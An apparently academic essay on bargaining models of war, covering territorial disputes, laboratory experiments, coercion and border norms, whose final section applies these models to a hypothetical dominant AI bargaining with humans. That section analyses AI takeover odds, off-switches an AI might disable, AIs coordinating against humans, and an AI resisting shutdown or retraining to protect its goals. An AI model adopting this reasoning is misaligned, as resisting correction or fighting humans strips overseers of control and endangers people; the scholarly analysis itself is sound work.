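3. If an outside event could end the talks, mix in the payoffs that would follow, giving them more weight the likelier the event is. If failure leads straight to a fight, use the threat point.
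4. Ask whether either side would do better by leaving or fighting, allowing for the time this would take. If one side would, treat that payoff as the least it will accept. If the two sides' minimum shares add up to more than the whole, no fixed division will satisfy both.
5. Ask whether one side could take part of the other's holdings without provoking a fight. If so, repeat the steps with the holdings that would remain.

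Suppose the firm and union in Barth's model have an old contract that pays workers 55 and leaves 45 for the firm. If the talks stall and everyone keeps working on the old terms, there is nothing more to divide and the wage stays at 55. But the workers could get 60 elsewhere, so the firm has to offer at least that much. If the union could strike indefinitely and the firm believed it would, the wage could rise to 70. The firm might doubt this, because strike pay is worth less to the workers than the old wage. If the strike fund would last only six months, even a credible threat would raise the wage only to about 60.2. Assuming the law prevents either side from taking the money by force, the wage will be between 60 and 70, and probably close to 60. The old wage has no effect on this result, even though it looks like the status quo.

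Sri Lanka's civil war, which began in 1983 when the Tamil Tigers tried to create a breakaway state, is a territorial example. Spaniel and colleagues describe how the Tigers held territory for more than two decades, with a capital and working courts, before the government defeated them. During the fighting, each side governed the territory it held and suffered losses from the war. The line between them was a front line, so the Tigers were protected mainly by their ability to slow an advance and inflict heavy losses.

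To illustrate the procedure with invented numbers, suppose the government holds 0.7 of the disputed territory and has a 0.9 chance of winning a war that lasts ten years and reduces each side's payoff by 0.05 a year. If both sides have an annual discount factor of 0.95, war is worth 0.80 to the government and 0.16 to the Tigers. The government will accept no less than 0.80, so the Tigers would have to give up at least a third of their territory. If the war ended at once, the government could expect 0.9, so the Tigers' ability to hold out would be worth a good deal to them.

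If the Tigers were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.75, war would be worth 0.24 to them. Added to the government's 0.80, this is more than the whole territory, so no fixed border would satisfy both sides. A deal to transfer most of the Tigers' territory after ten years would not solve this, because they would prefer to fight when the handover was due.

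## Testing the predictions against experiments and state borders

Nobody can observe the odds of winning a real war before it starts, and states often hide what they know about them. Experimenters can set the odds, the costs and the starting shares themselves and watch how people bargain. But their participants are usually students dividing small sums of money, so the history of state borders is a useful second test. The stakes there are real, although outsiders have to guess the odds and costs.

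### Bargaining before a simulated war

In one experiment, 144 students at the University of Virginia bargained in pairs over $10. The first player started with $3 and the second with $7, the same proportions as in the running example. The first player demanded a sum, and the second could accept or make a counter-offer, which reduced the total to $9. The first player then had to take the counter-offer or start a fight. A fight gave the winner all $9 and cost each player $2. Both players knew the first player's chance of winning, which was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%.

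The prediction comes from working backwards. With an 80% chance of winning, a fight is worth 0.8 × $9 − $2 = $5.20 to the first player. Players can propose only whole dollars, so the second player has to offer the first at least $6 to prevent a fight and can keep $3. The first player can therefore open by demanding $7 and leaving the second player $3. The same reasoning gives opening demands of $1, $3 and $5 when the chance of winning is 20%, 40% and 60%.

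The starting shares do not affect these calculations, because a player who rejects the last offer cannot go back to them. A first player with a 20% chance of winning should end up with $1, even after starting with $3. In the war-option model, the players would keep the original split at those odds, since neither would gain from fighting. The experiment therefore tests bargaining from a threat point.

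Each student played ten rounds against randomly chosen opponents, and the odds changed after the fifth. Opening demands rose with the chance of winning, but less steeply than the theory predicts. First players with poor odds asked for more than predicted. About a quarter of the interactions ended in a fight, although the theory predicts none when both sides know the odds and costs. Overall, fights were about as common when the odds were lopsided as when they were close to even.

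The gaps between prediction and behaviour were not concentrated at 20% and 80%, so the experimenters looked for an explanation other than people treating small chances as larger than they are. They fitted a quantal response model, in which people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the precision they estimated, a player who would gain $1 by accepting an offer accepts it about 75% of the time, and a player who would gain 10 cents accepts it about 53% of the time.

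Because players make mistakes of this kind, a counter-offer barely better than fighting has almost an even chance of starting a fight, so a sensible second player offers more. The first player can expect this better offer and so risks less by making a demand that might be refused. In the fitted model, a first player with a 20% chance of winning could expect about $1 after a refused demand, compared with nothing under perfect play. This explains the high opening demands of weak players without assuming that anyone cared about fairness. The model also predicts roughly the right amount of conflict, but it doesn't predict the rise in fighting in the later rounds when the first player had an 80% chance of winning.

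Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) found that the balance of power did not affect the likelihood of conflict when an outside party, such as a mediator, proposed the division. When the players chose their own demands, conflict was more likely if one was much stronger. They attribute this to uncertainty about what the other side will demand. The Virginia students also chose their own demands, but their overall rate of fighting did not depend on the odds, so the laboratory evidence on this point is mixed.

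### How strongly fallbacks change the deal

Other experiments leave out the fight and give each player a sum to fall back on. Under the Nash solution, a player should gain 50 cents in the settlement if their own fallback rises by $1 or their opponent's drops by $1. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, found that both effects were only about half as large as predicted. Moderate changes in the stakes made little difference, and the shortfall appeared in late rounds as well as early ones.

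Risk aversion does not explain this result. For common kinds of risk-averse player, the theory still predicts that the two effects together will be at least as large as for risk-neutral players. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs fits the main results better. Quantal response, which did fairly well with the simulated wars, had mixed success here.

*How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) then tested whether people would use their advantage more fully if they had earned it and if an equal split would cost them money. The experiment recruited 176 people at the University of Aberdeen, mostly students. Before bargaining over £10, participants spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, and each string they finished added 15p to their fallback. Some had shorter strings than others, which made large differences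 between fallbacks likely. In 24% of pairs, one player earned a fallback worth more than half of the £10.

In some pairs, the two players each made one demand simultaneously. If the demands added up to no more than £10, both players received what they had asked for; otherwise, both received their fallbacks. The other pairs had two minutes to exchange as many proposals as they liked. They reached agreement 80% of the time, compared with 62% for the pairs who made simultaneous demands.

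The next table shows the estimated rise in a player's demand if that player's fallback went up by £1 and the opponent's went down by £1. The theory predicts a rise of £1 in every row.

| Bargaining format | Fallbacks | Rise in demand |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous demands | Both below half | £0.27 |
| Free exchange of proposals | Both below half | £0.67 |
| Simultaneous demands | One above half | £0.70 |
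| Free exchange of proposals | One above half | £0.82 |

The estimate in the last row is too close to £1 to rule out the theoretical prediction. Among pairs that reached agreement, it is £0.87. People with a strong fallback therefore used most of their advantage when they could exchange proposals and when an equal split would have left them worse off than no deal.

The equal split explains much of the difference between the rows. When both fallbacks were below half, 54% of the agreements reached through simultaneous demands and 42% of those reached through proposals were exactly 50–50. When one fallback was above half, those shares were 5% and 8%. Two players who have to guess each other's demands may settle on the equal split because it is the obvious choice. It is less appealing when one of them could get more by refusing it.

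Anbarci and Feltovich describe other experiments in which people behaved differently just because an equal split was available. In one, proposers could demand either 85% of the money or a single alternative share, and they chose 85% much less often when the alternative was exactly 50% than when it was 45% or 55%. In another, people rejected a demand for 80% much more often if the proposer could have offered an equal split.

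Earning the fallback seems to have mattered less than expected. When demands were simultaneous and fallbacks were below half, the response was no stronger than in the 2013 experiment, which assigned fallbacks at random. In a later experiment, Feltovich compared earned and assigned fallbacks directly and found a small but statistically significant increase when participants had earned them.

### Whether an alternative only sets a floor

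*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared two ways of predicting how an outside option affects a deal. Economists had often used the option as the disagreement payoff in the Nash solution, where it shifts the whole deal. The other approach treats it only as a floor, which matters only if the option is better than the deal the bargainer would otherwise get. Predictions that treated the option as a floor did better in the experiment.

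But a larger test, Kahn and Murnighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), largely contradicted the theoretical predictions. It varied the cost of delay, the risk that talks would end, the outside option, the right to leave and the identity of the first player, with two settings for each and 32 combinations in all. Many outcomes were inefficient. Players without an outside option asked for more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this.

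Behaviour still moved in the predicted direction. Anbarci and Feltovich report that changes in bargaining power had between 48% and 88% of the predicted effect, depending on whether they measured demands or payoffs, and for the first or second player. An analyst could therefore use the theory to predict who would gain from a change in bargaining power, but would expect a smaller gain than the formula predicts.

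The Aberdeen results are also relevant to this question because participants who exchanged proposals could end the talks at any time and take their fallbacks. If the floor rule were exactly right, changes in fallbacks would have no effect while both were below half, but would have their full effect once one was above half.

The estimates of £0.67 and £0.82 lie between these patterns. Fallbacks mattered even when nobody would have used them, but they mattered more once an equal split was no longer acceptable to both sides. This is an imperfect test of the floor rule, because theorists derived the rule for negotiations in which delay leaves the parties worse off, and in Aberdeen the money kept its full value until the deadline.

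The results support the war-option model's claim that a party resists terms worse than its alternative more strongly than they support the exact share the model assigns that party. Under Powell's rules, a dissatisfied party gets no more than its war payoff. In the laboratory, people often shared some of the surplus with the party in that position, as models with less one-sided rules would predict.

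### What students dividing small sums can show

Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce a threat to someone's life or country. The Virginia students could lose $2 from a fight, and most earned $18 to $25 for an hour. Even the strongest player won only 80% of the time and could not stop the loser from playing the next round. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond to changes in power than of what a party would do if it expected to dominate permanently.

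Social pressure can also outweigh power when people bargain in person. In a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, pairs bargained face to face over money and had to sign a joint record of their agreement. One member of each pair had a fallback worth about 80% of the total, and the other had almost nothing. Many pairs still split the money equally, so the stronger member accepted much less than she could have had by refusing.

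In a second experiment, Hoffman and Spitzer let participants win the stronger position in a game of skill and told them that using it was acceptable. Telling them this had more effect than letting them win the position, but the stronger player still received less than the fallback on average. Later experimenters concealed participants' identities, which made it easier to take advantage of a partner without embarrassment. Many agreements in Aberdeen were still 50–50, which shows that anonymity does not remove the norm of equal division.

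Multiplying a theoretical settlement between states by the measured 0.67 or 0.82 would be a mistake, because governments have advisers, long negotiations and publics to satisfy, and may care little about an opponent's payoff. They also lack the clear information about fallbacks that the students had. The experiments are more useful for showing that both parties can be drawn to an obvious dividing line even when bargaining theory favours another one. Strangers splitting money are drawn to equal division, and states might be drawn in the same way to a river, an old provincial boundary or the line before a war.

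### Why states claim so little

Most territorial disputes concern a particular province, valley or group of islands, although a powerful country could demand most of a weaker neighbour's territory if the two bargained over all their combined land. Schultz and Goemans (2019), in *Aims, claims, and the bargaining model of war*, explain this by dropping the assumption that states always want more land. A state may have little use for additional territory, or the burden of absorbing and controlling the land and its inhabitants may outweigh the benefit.

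A state with limited aims may have nothing to gain from a war it would probably win. Suppose a state holds 0.3 of a region and loses everything if defeated, but wants only a certain amount of land if it wins. Fighting reduces its payoff by 0.1, as in the running example. The table shows what war is worth to it.

| Most land the state wants | War payoff with 0.8 chance of winning | War payoff if victory is certain |
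|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

A state that wants 0.4 gains nothing from a general war even if it is sure to win, while a state that wants the whole region gains a great deal. If the two had identical armies, an analyst who looked only at their power would expect the same demands from both.

A state with limited aims can still credibly threaten to fight for a small claim. The first state might be able to fight for just the extra 0.1, with an 80% chance of winning it, and lose only 0.02 from fighting. That war would be worth 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.06 more to the state than leaving the border alone, so its threat would be credible. If it were certain to win, the gain would rise to 0.08, but the state would still want only the extra 0.1.

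Earlier models generally imply that a small demand weakens a threat. A challenger who expects to do well in a war has reason to ask for more, so a small demand can suggest weakness. Schultz and Goemans show that a small demand can be credible and effective once some states are known to have limited aims. The resulting settlement can also survive changes in relative power, because a stronger challenger does not necessarily want more.

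They tested this account with maps of the areas that states claimed from each other between 1947 and 2000. The size of a claim was only weakly related to the two states' relative power, and even dramatic changes in power did not affect it. Challengers with smaller claims were more likely to receive some concession.

These findings count against using power alone to predict the size of a territorial demand. Under both the threat-point and war-option models, a large enough gain in power should lead to larger demands. The steady size of claims does not fit this prediction if states value all land equally.

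Very destructive wars could account for part of the pattern. If a challenger holding 0.3 would lose 0.5 by fighting and its opponent would lose 0.1, the border stays in place in the war-option model whenever the challenger's chance of winning is between 0.2 and 0.8. This could explain why a shift in power creates no dispute, but it explains less well why a state that already has a dispute keeps claiming the same area after becoming much stronger.

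The data also have limits as a test of settlements. A claim is an opening position, and power may affect what a state finally receives more than it affects what the state asks for. Governments may make small claims where they already expect a concession, so the higher success rate of small claims does not prove that reducing a demand makes it more likely to succeed. Since the data begin in 1947, they cannot show whether states behaved the same way when conquest was more widely accepted.

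### Why strong states' threats fail

A strong state can ask for a limited area and still misjudge how much its opponent will concede. In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded a naval base at Hankö, a change to the border on the Karelian Isthmus, anchorage in Finnish ports and several islands from Finland to protect Leningrad from a future German attack. Stalin expected the Soviet army to win easily if Finland refused, but he wanted to avoid a war because it would distract from the one in Europe and might lead Britain, France or the United States to intervene.

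Soviet negotiators spent months trying to discover how much Finland would give up. At one point they went through a map, asking about individual islands. Both sides made proposals, and Stalin reduced some of his demands, but they did not agree. The Soviet Union attacked on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, in which perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died, Finland ceded more territory than Stalin had originally asked for.

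Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses this case to explain why military strength does not guarantee that a threat will succeed. The coercer, the state making the threat, wants large concessions without having to fight a war. Demanding more increases what it gains if the target gives in but makes refusal more likely. Greater power can lead the coercer to accept more of this risk. A threat counts as a failure if the coercer has to fight, even if it later wins. The American threat against Iraq therefore failed when Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1991, although the military campaign that followed succeeded.

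Sechser's second conclusion is that threats can succeed more often against targets with a reputation for resolve, meaning a willingness to fight instead of conceding. A coercer who knows that the target is determined has reason to ask for less, and a modest demand is easier to accept, although each success then brings the coercer less.

A simple calculation produces both effects. Suppose the target owns the disputed land, the coercer can make one demand, and refusal leads to war. The coercer does not know the target's cost of fighting and considers every value in a range equally likely. The table gives the demand with the highest expected payoff and the resulting chance of war.

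| Coercer's chance of winning | Coercer's cost | Range of target's cost | Best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.79 | 47.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.65 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.85 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | 1 | 25% |

In the second row, fighting would do the coercer less harm, so it demands more and accepts a greater risk of refusal. In the third row, the target is likely to be more resolute, so the coercer demands less and war becomes less likely.

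Raising the coercer's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7 does not change the chance of war in this calculation, because the demand and the amount the target is willing to concede both rise by 0.1. At 0.9, the chance of war falls because the coercer demands everything and cannot ask for more. The link between power and failed threats therefore depends on the kind of power, and here it is strongest when power reduces what the coercer loses by fighting.

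Targets may also refuse for reasons that the calculation leaves out. Sechser notes that people in ultimatum experiments, where one player proposes a division and the other can only accept or reject it, often reject unfairly low offers even though they then get nothing. Governments may react similarly to humiliating demands. A weak state also has to consider what a strong neighbour might demand next. Giving up an island that seems minor on its own becomes a more serious loss if it would encourage a demand for the mainland.

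A state that doubts its threats will work can seize the land without demanding it first. The political scientist Dan Altman argued in 2017 that states take territory from their adversaries by such faits accomplis, not by coercion. If he is right, records of successful threats give a poor picture of how borders change, because they miss the cases in which the stronger state never gave the victim a chance to concede.

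A seizure also changes who holds the land while the weaker side decides whether to fight. A coercer whose threat fails has to advance across a defended border to take the land. If the coercer has already seized it, the victim may have to attack to recover it, which can be harder than defending it would have been.

### Two rules for ending a war

When fighting has moved the front line, the parties must decide which territorial holdings a peace treaty should recognise. Diplomats have traditionally used two rules. Under *status quo ante bellum*, Latin for "the state of affairs before the war", each side returns to the pre-war line. Under *uti possidetis*, "as you possess", each side keeps what it holds when the fighting stops.

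The Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, followed the first rule. The Korean armistice of 1953 was closer to the second, since it put the dividing line near the positions the armies had reached. The 1940 settlement between Finland and the Soviet Union followed neither rule, since Finland gave up land its army still held.

International lawyers also use *uti possidetis* for the practice of turning colonial administrative boundaries into the borders of newly independent states. Possession here means the area that belonged to a colony or province, whoever controlled it on the ground. This version of the rule therefore preserves existing boundaries, which the battlefield version can replace.

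Either rule works only if both sides prefer the line it sets to more fighting. Suppose an attacker started with 0.3 of a region and holds 0.55 when the fighting stops. If the war resumed, the attacker would have a 0.6 chance of winning everything, and each side would lose a further 0.1. Resuming the war would be worth 0.5 to the attacker and 0.3 to the defender. Both would accept the present front line, but the attacker would rather fight than return to 0.3.

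If the attacker were close to exhaustion, resuming the war might reduce its payoff from fighting by 0.35, to only 0.25. Both sides would then accept either the old border or the front line, so power would not determine which one they chose. A familiar rule could settle the choice by identifying a line that each side expected the other to accept, much as students dividing money can settle on an equal split.

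The rule that the parties expect the treaty to follow affects how they fight beforehand. An attack just before a ceasefire that gains 0.05 of territory and loses 0.02 in the fighting is worthwhile if the attacker expects to keep what it holds, but if it expects to return to the old border, it only loses the 0.02. An attacker certain it would have to give back its gains would have no territorial reason to start the war.

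The prospect of being forced to give up gains can deter war even if it isn't certain. In the running example, war is worth 0.7 to the stronger side if it can keep what it wins. If others forced it back to the pre-war line, it would have its original 0.3 minus the 0.1 lost in fighting, or 0.2. It would therefore prefer peace if it thought the chance of being forced back was more than 80%.

### Why borders last

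Many countries have become much stronger or weaker without their borders moving. One possible explanation is that states have limited aims. Another is the cost of absorbing new territory, but the two overlap, because Schultz and Goemans count this cost among the reasons that states do not want more land, along with its limited benefits.

Even a winnable war can be unattractive if absorbing the conquered land uses up much of its value. Suppose a state holds 0.3 of a region and could conquer the remaining 0.7, but controlling a hostile population would use up three-quarters of the conquered land's value. Victory would leave the state with 0.3 + 0.175 = 0.475. With the running example's 0.8 chance of winning and 0.1 loss from fighting, war would be worth 0.8 × 0.475 − 0.1 = 0.28, slightly less than the 0.3 the state already has.

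This explanation should be strongest where the inhabitants would resist and the land produces little without their cooperation. It is weaker for an empty island or an oilfield that a small garrison could hold. A state willing to remove the population instead of governing it would also find the territory easier to control, which would make conquest more attractive.

A second explanation is the norm against changing borders by force, which the political scientist Mark Zacher called the territorial integrity norm. A government may follow it because it believes conquest is wrong or because other states punish those who break it. These motives are hard to tell apart when governments comply. But if a state could take valuable land easily and without punishment and still refrained, that would be good evidence that the norm itself affected its decision.

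Third parties can protect a border whether or not the attacker respects the norm. In 1991 the United States and its allies expelled the Iraqi army from Kuwait in six weeks of combat. Iraq had tried to absorb the whole country, so limited Iraqi aims cannot explain Kuwait's survival. Outside protection can be less dependable. Stalin attacked Finland even though he worried that other powers might intervene.

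The evidence on claim sizes suggests that limited aims explain what states ask for better than third parties do. If fear of outside intervention were the main restraint, a state that became strong enough to defy its opponents should enlarge its claims. Schultz and Goemans found no such response to dramatic changes in power. Third parties may still explain why states with small claims do not use force to satisfy them.

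A norm could also keep claims small by making governments justify them with a treaty, an old map or the history of a particular province. A stronger military would not give a state grounds of this kind for a larger claim. The claims data therefore cannot show whether states have limited aims or are held back by a norm about which demands are respectable. Comparing periods before and after the norm became established would help, if the comparison also accounted for changes in the value of land and the cost of war.

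Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised the question of whether the norm was weakening. A violation alone does not settle this, since others can continue to enforce the rule. Stronger evidence would be more attempted conquests, wider recognition of the resulting borders, or lighter penalties for conquerors. Recognition matters because it changes what later negotiators treat as the status quo. The victim has to bargain to get a seized area back if other governments accept it as the conqueror's, but the conqueror has to bargain to keep it if they still recognise the old border.

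## Applying the test to a dominant AI facing humans

Current AI models are not dominant bargainers. They own nothing, courts do not enforce their agreements, and the companies that run them can retrain or delete them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, class today's systems as low-power, meaning that humans can reliably control them however much the two sides' aims conflict. Their example is GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The paper also mentions Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and considered too good at exploiting security flaws to release to the public. That skill alone would not make an AI dominant. It would also have to keep running while its owner and several governments tried to stop it, and hold something they could not take back.

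Current AI systems sometimes bargain badly even over small things. Salib and Goldstein cite a report of a customer who talked a company's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order.

The dominant AI is hypothetical, so any numbers for it have to come from argument. The most important are its chance of winning a fight with humans, what it would lose by fighting, what it already holds, how much more it wants, and what it would lose by ending cooperation with humans.

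### The chance of winning

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to this case and includes the current division, q. War destroys a proportion d of the resource, and the winner takes what remains. If the AI wins with probability p, its war payoff is p(1 − d), and it prefers war to the status quo only if this is more than q. With even odds and a fifth of the resource destroyed, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the AI. Comparing the war payoff with the status quo also determines whether a party is dissatisfied in the war-option model.

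Goldstein does not put a number on p, but he gives several reasons why humans and AIs would probably disagree about it:

- A score on a multiple-choice test of AI ability has no obvious conversion into a chance of victory.
- Human rivals have often fought over the same territory before, but humans and AIs have no earlier wars to learn from.
- Biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on an opponent made of silicon.
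- AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds, and they often behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in which developers tested them.

Human overconfidence could make the disagreement worse. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile, and so to put humanity's chance of victory at 1. If the AI put its own chance at 0.8, the two sides' combined losses from war would have to reach 0.8, instead of 0.2, before they could settle.

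The value of p also depends on who would fight. Goldstein borrows Schelling's example of a mob of twenty that fails to overpower one man with six bullets because its members cannot coordinate. A thousand AI systems with different designs and aims might have the same problem. But Salib and Goldstein point out that copies of one system with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker. Separate systems might also learn to work together. Goldstein imagines them first going on strike at the companies that employ them, then pooling money for research and eventually funding their own police forces. An analyst should therefore estimate p for the largest group that would act together in a fight, which may be much smaller than the whole population of AIs.

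### The cost of fighting

In Goldstein's version of the model, each side loses a fixed proportion of what it expected to win. In the next table that proportion is 0.2, so that war destroys as much as in the running example.

| AI's chance of winning | AI's war payoff | Humans' war payoff | Bargaining range for the AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.64 to 0.84 |
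| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 to 1 |

The upper end of the range is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), the share at which humans would do equally well by fighting. (Goldstein prints it as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the humans' war payoff.)

When the AI is certain to win, it bears the whole loss, because humans expected to win nothing. Splitting the surplus equally would then leave humans with 0.1. This probably overstates their position, because humans would also lose lives in a war, and those losses do not shrink as their chance of winning falls. A fixed cost of fighting, c_H, accounts for these losses.

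Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He reasons that conflict involves smaller losses as the disparity in power grows, so strategic models don't apply to people stepping on anthills. The formulas still give an answer in such a case. If the AI were certain to win and war destroyed only 0.01 of the resource, the AI would accept no less than 0.99, leaving humans at most 0.01.

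Salib and Goldstein adopt a similar limit. They call a system high-power if it could reliably overpower humanity, and moderate-power if it might escape human control but would run some risk in an all-out conflict. Their argument covers only moderate-power systems, which they define as a wide range around human ability. The AI in the running example is moderate-power because it would lose one fight in five.

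Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it could ignore its losses from fighting. It would need deadly weapons that were cheap to make and left the world's resources intact. It would also have to act too quickly for humans to destroy those resources themselves, as retreating armies have done by burning their own crops. As a modern equivalent, they suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips. This could hurt an AI badly while doing much less harm to humans, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware.

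If such a system would destroy 0.3 of the resource's value to the AI and had an even chance of working, it would lower the AI's war payoff by 0.15, from 0.7 to 0.55 in the running example. An emergency off-switch would instead reduce the AI's odds of winning. If it stopped the AI half the time, the chance of an AI victory would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and its war payoff from 0.7 to 0.3, which is just low enough to preserve the boundary. Salib and Goldstein argue more generally that even an unreliable switch could deter an attack. But the AI might disable either system before the fight, and this becomes more likely as it becomes more dominant.

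### What the AI holds under present law

The running example gives the AI 0.3 of the resource. Under present law it would own nothing, because an AI system is the property of the company that created it. It may use a lot of computing power, but its owner can withdraw that power at any time. If talks fail, the AI's legal fallback is therefore close to zero.

A party with nothing to lose will fight even when it is unlikely to win. If fighting reduces the AI's payoff by 0.1 and its fallback is zero, it prefers to fight whenever its chance of winning is above 0.1. If the law securely gave it 0.3, its chance would have to be above 0.4. Current law gives an AI nothing secure, so an AI could be willing to fight long before it was dominant.

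Salib and Goldstein explain why a company that owns an AI would probably use its power over it. A system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The company benefits from replacing the AI, while the risk of retaliation extends to everyone who might help the company, possibly all of humanity. The AI has a strong reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals if someone turns it off or gives it different ones.

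They model the conflict as a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other side. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Ignoring means getting on with other things. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
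| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

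Only the order of the payoffs matters. That order depends on the assumptions that a successful attacker gets to use resources the victim would have consumed, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war in which both sides attack is more destructive than a one-sided strike. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible. For instance, if the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent were 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would want to break a peace that it expected the other to keep.

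The game does not let the players propose a division, but being able to propose one would not help them. Peace is worth 6,000 in total, and each side can get 5,000 by attacking while the other is peaceful, so a division that deterred both would have to total 10,000. This is an extreme form of the first-strike problem described earlier.

If the game describes the situation correctly, failed talks lead to war, and the threat point is the right disagreement point. Neither side can count on keeping what it has, because each expects the other to attack.

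Protecting AIs from deletion would not reliably solve the problem. Salib and Goldstein consider a law that lets humans keep an AI working for them but penalises them for destroying it. The AI can then obey or attack. If it obeys while humans exploit it, it gets 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it would get from war. Humans get 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

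This peace depends on the exact payoffs. Suppose an attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of that payoff to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. They would then have less than 3,000 left and would do better to ignore the AI, which could attack them. The AI might also expect humans to repeal a protection that only made them worse off, which would give it a reason to attack first.

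### How much the AI wants

A dominant AI might leave humans alone because it wanted little of what they had, much as many states seem to have limited territorial aims. Goldstein thinks that AIs may care little about physical territory and that a conflict might instead be over access to information or control of parts of the internet. Human farmland could then be safer than human computer networks.

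There are also reasons to expect more ambitious aims. Goldstein notes that more power and resources would help an AI pursue almost any goal. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many primes, so it could always use another computer. To treat an AI as a party with limited aims, an analyst would need evidence that extra resources would soon stop being useful to it.

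An AI with modest aims might still fight if its own survival is in dispute. An AI that wants only to keep one data centre running would lose everything it values if that data centre closed, so it might fight its owner's plan to close it even with little chance of winning. But humans could satisfy this AI by giving it secure control of the building, which might be a tiny fraction of what they own.

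The same reasoning helps determine how much to offer a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what humans want. Suppose taking over is worth 1 to the AI and an attempt has a 0.2 chance of success. If the AI would lose 0.1 by fighting and has nothing else to lose, an attempt is worth 0.1 to it. Humans have to offer something that the AI values at 0.1 or more and believes it will receive. An offer of a third of the resource could fail if the AI expected its owner to take that share back.

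### What the AI would lose by ending cooperation

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. The aim is to make continued trade worth more to both sides than an attack.

Contracts make trade possible between parties who don't trust each other. Without a contract, a buyer does best by taking the goods without paying, and a seller does best by taking the money without delivering. Each expects this of the other, so they don't trade, and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3. If a court can make a defaulting party pay, both do better by keeping their promises. AIs would also need property rights to keep what they earned. The right to sue would stop people from using threats of destruction to force unfair terms on them.

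A contract not to go to war would be useless, because the war might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on ordinary deals, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. In their model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 deals both have more than the 5,000 they could have got by attacking.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
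| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Attacking is no longer the better choice if the other side is willing to trade. It is still the better choice if the other side is about to attack, so war remains a possible equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein think the large gains from trade would draw both sides towards peace. They also recommend granting the rights early. Humans could take the full value of a weak AI's work, so by agreeing to share it they would be giving up something they could have kept, which would be a credible sign that they meant to cooperate.

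Patience matters more than Salib and Goldstein allow. They leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But if the AI is impatient enough, no number of deals would be enough. An endless series of deals, each worth 3, has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if the discount factor δ is above 0.9994 per deal. With one deal a day, that threshold is an annual discount factor of about 0.80. With one deal a year, the AI would have to value next year's payoffs almost exactly as much as this year's. Larger or more frequent deals would make the condition easier to meet.

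The model also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if the attack wiped out everything it had earned before. In a three-round version in the article's appendix, cooperation gives each side 4 a round, or 12 in total, while attacking a cooperative opponent gives a total of 10. If the AI could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the last round would add 10, for a total of 18. Peace would then require that neither side knew when trade would end. Salib and Goldstein assume this in their main game, but they do not explain why an attacker would lose its past earnings.

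The larger uncertainty is whether humans would have anything to sell. An AI might at first buy land or materials, but once it owned those, humans would have only their work left to trade. Salib and Goldstein think this work could remain valuable even if AIs became better at everything. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing them would cost her $500 in fees, so she is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

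An AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers. Humans do not need advanced chips to live, so employing them would free chips for the AI's other work. An AI short of energy would have less reason to employ humans, because they need energy too. It might instead seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. The value of human work therefore depends on what the AI is short of, as well as how capable it is.

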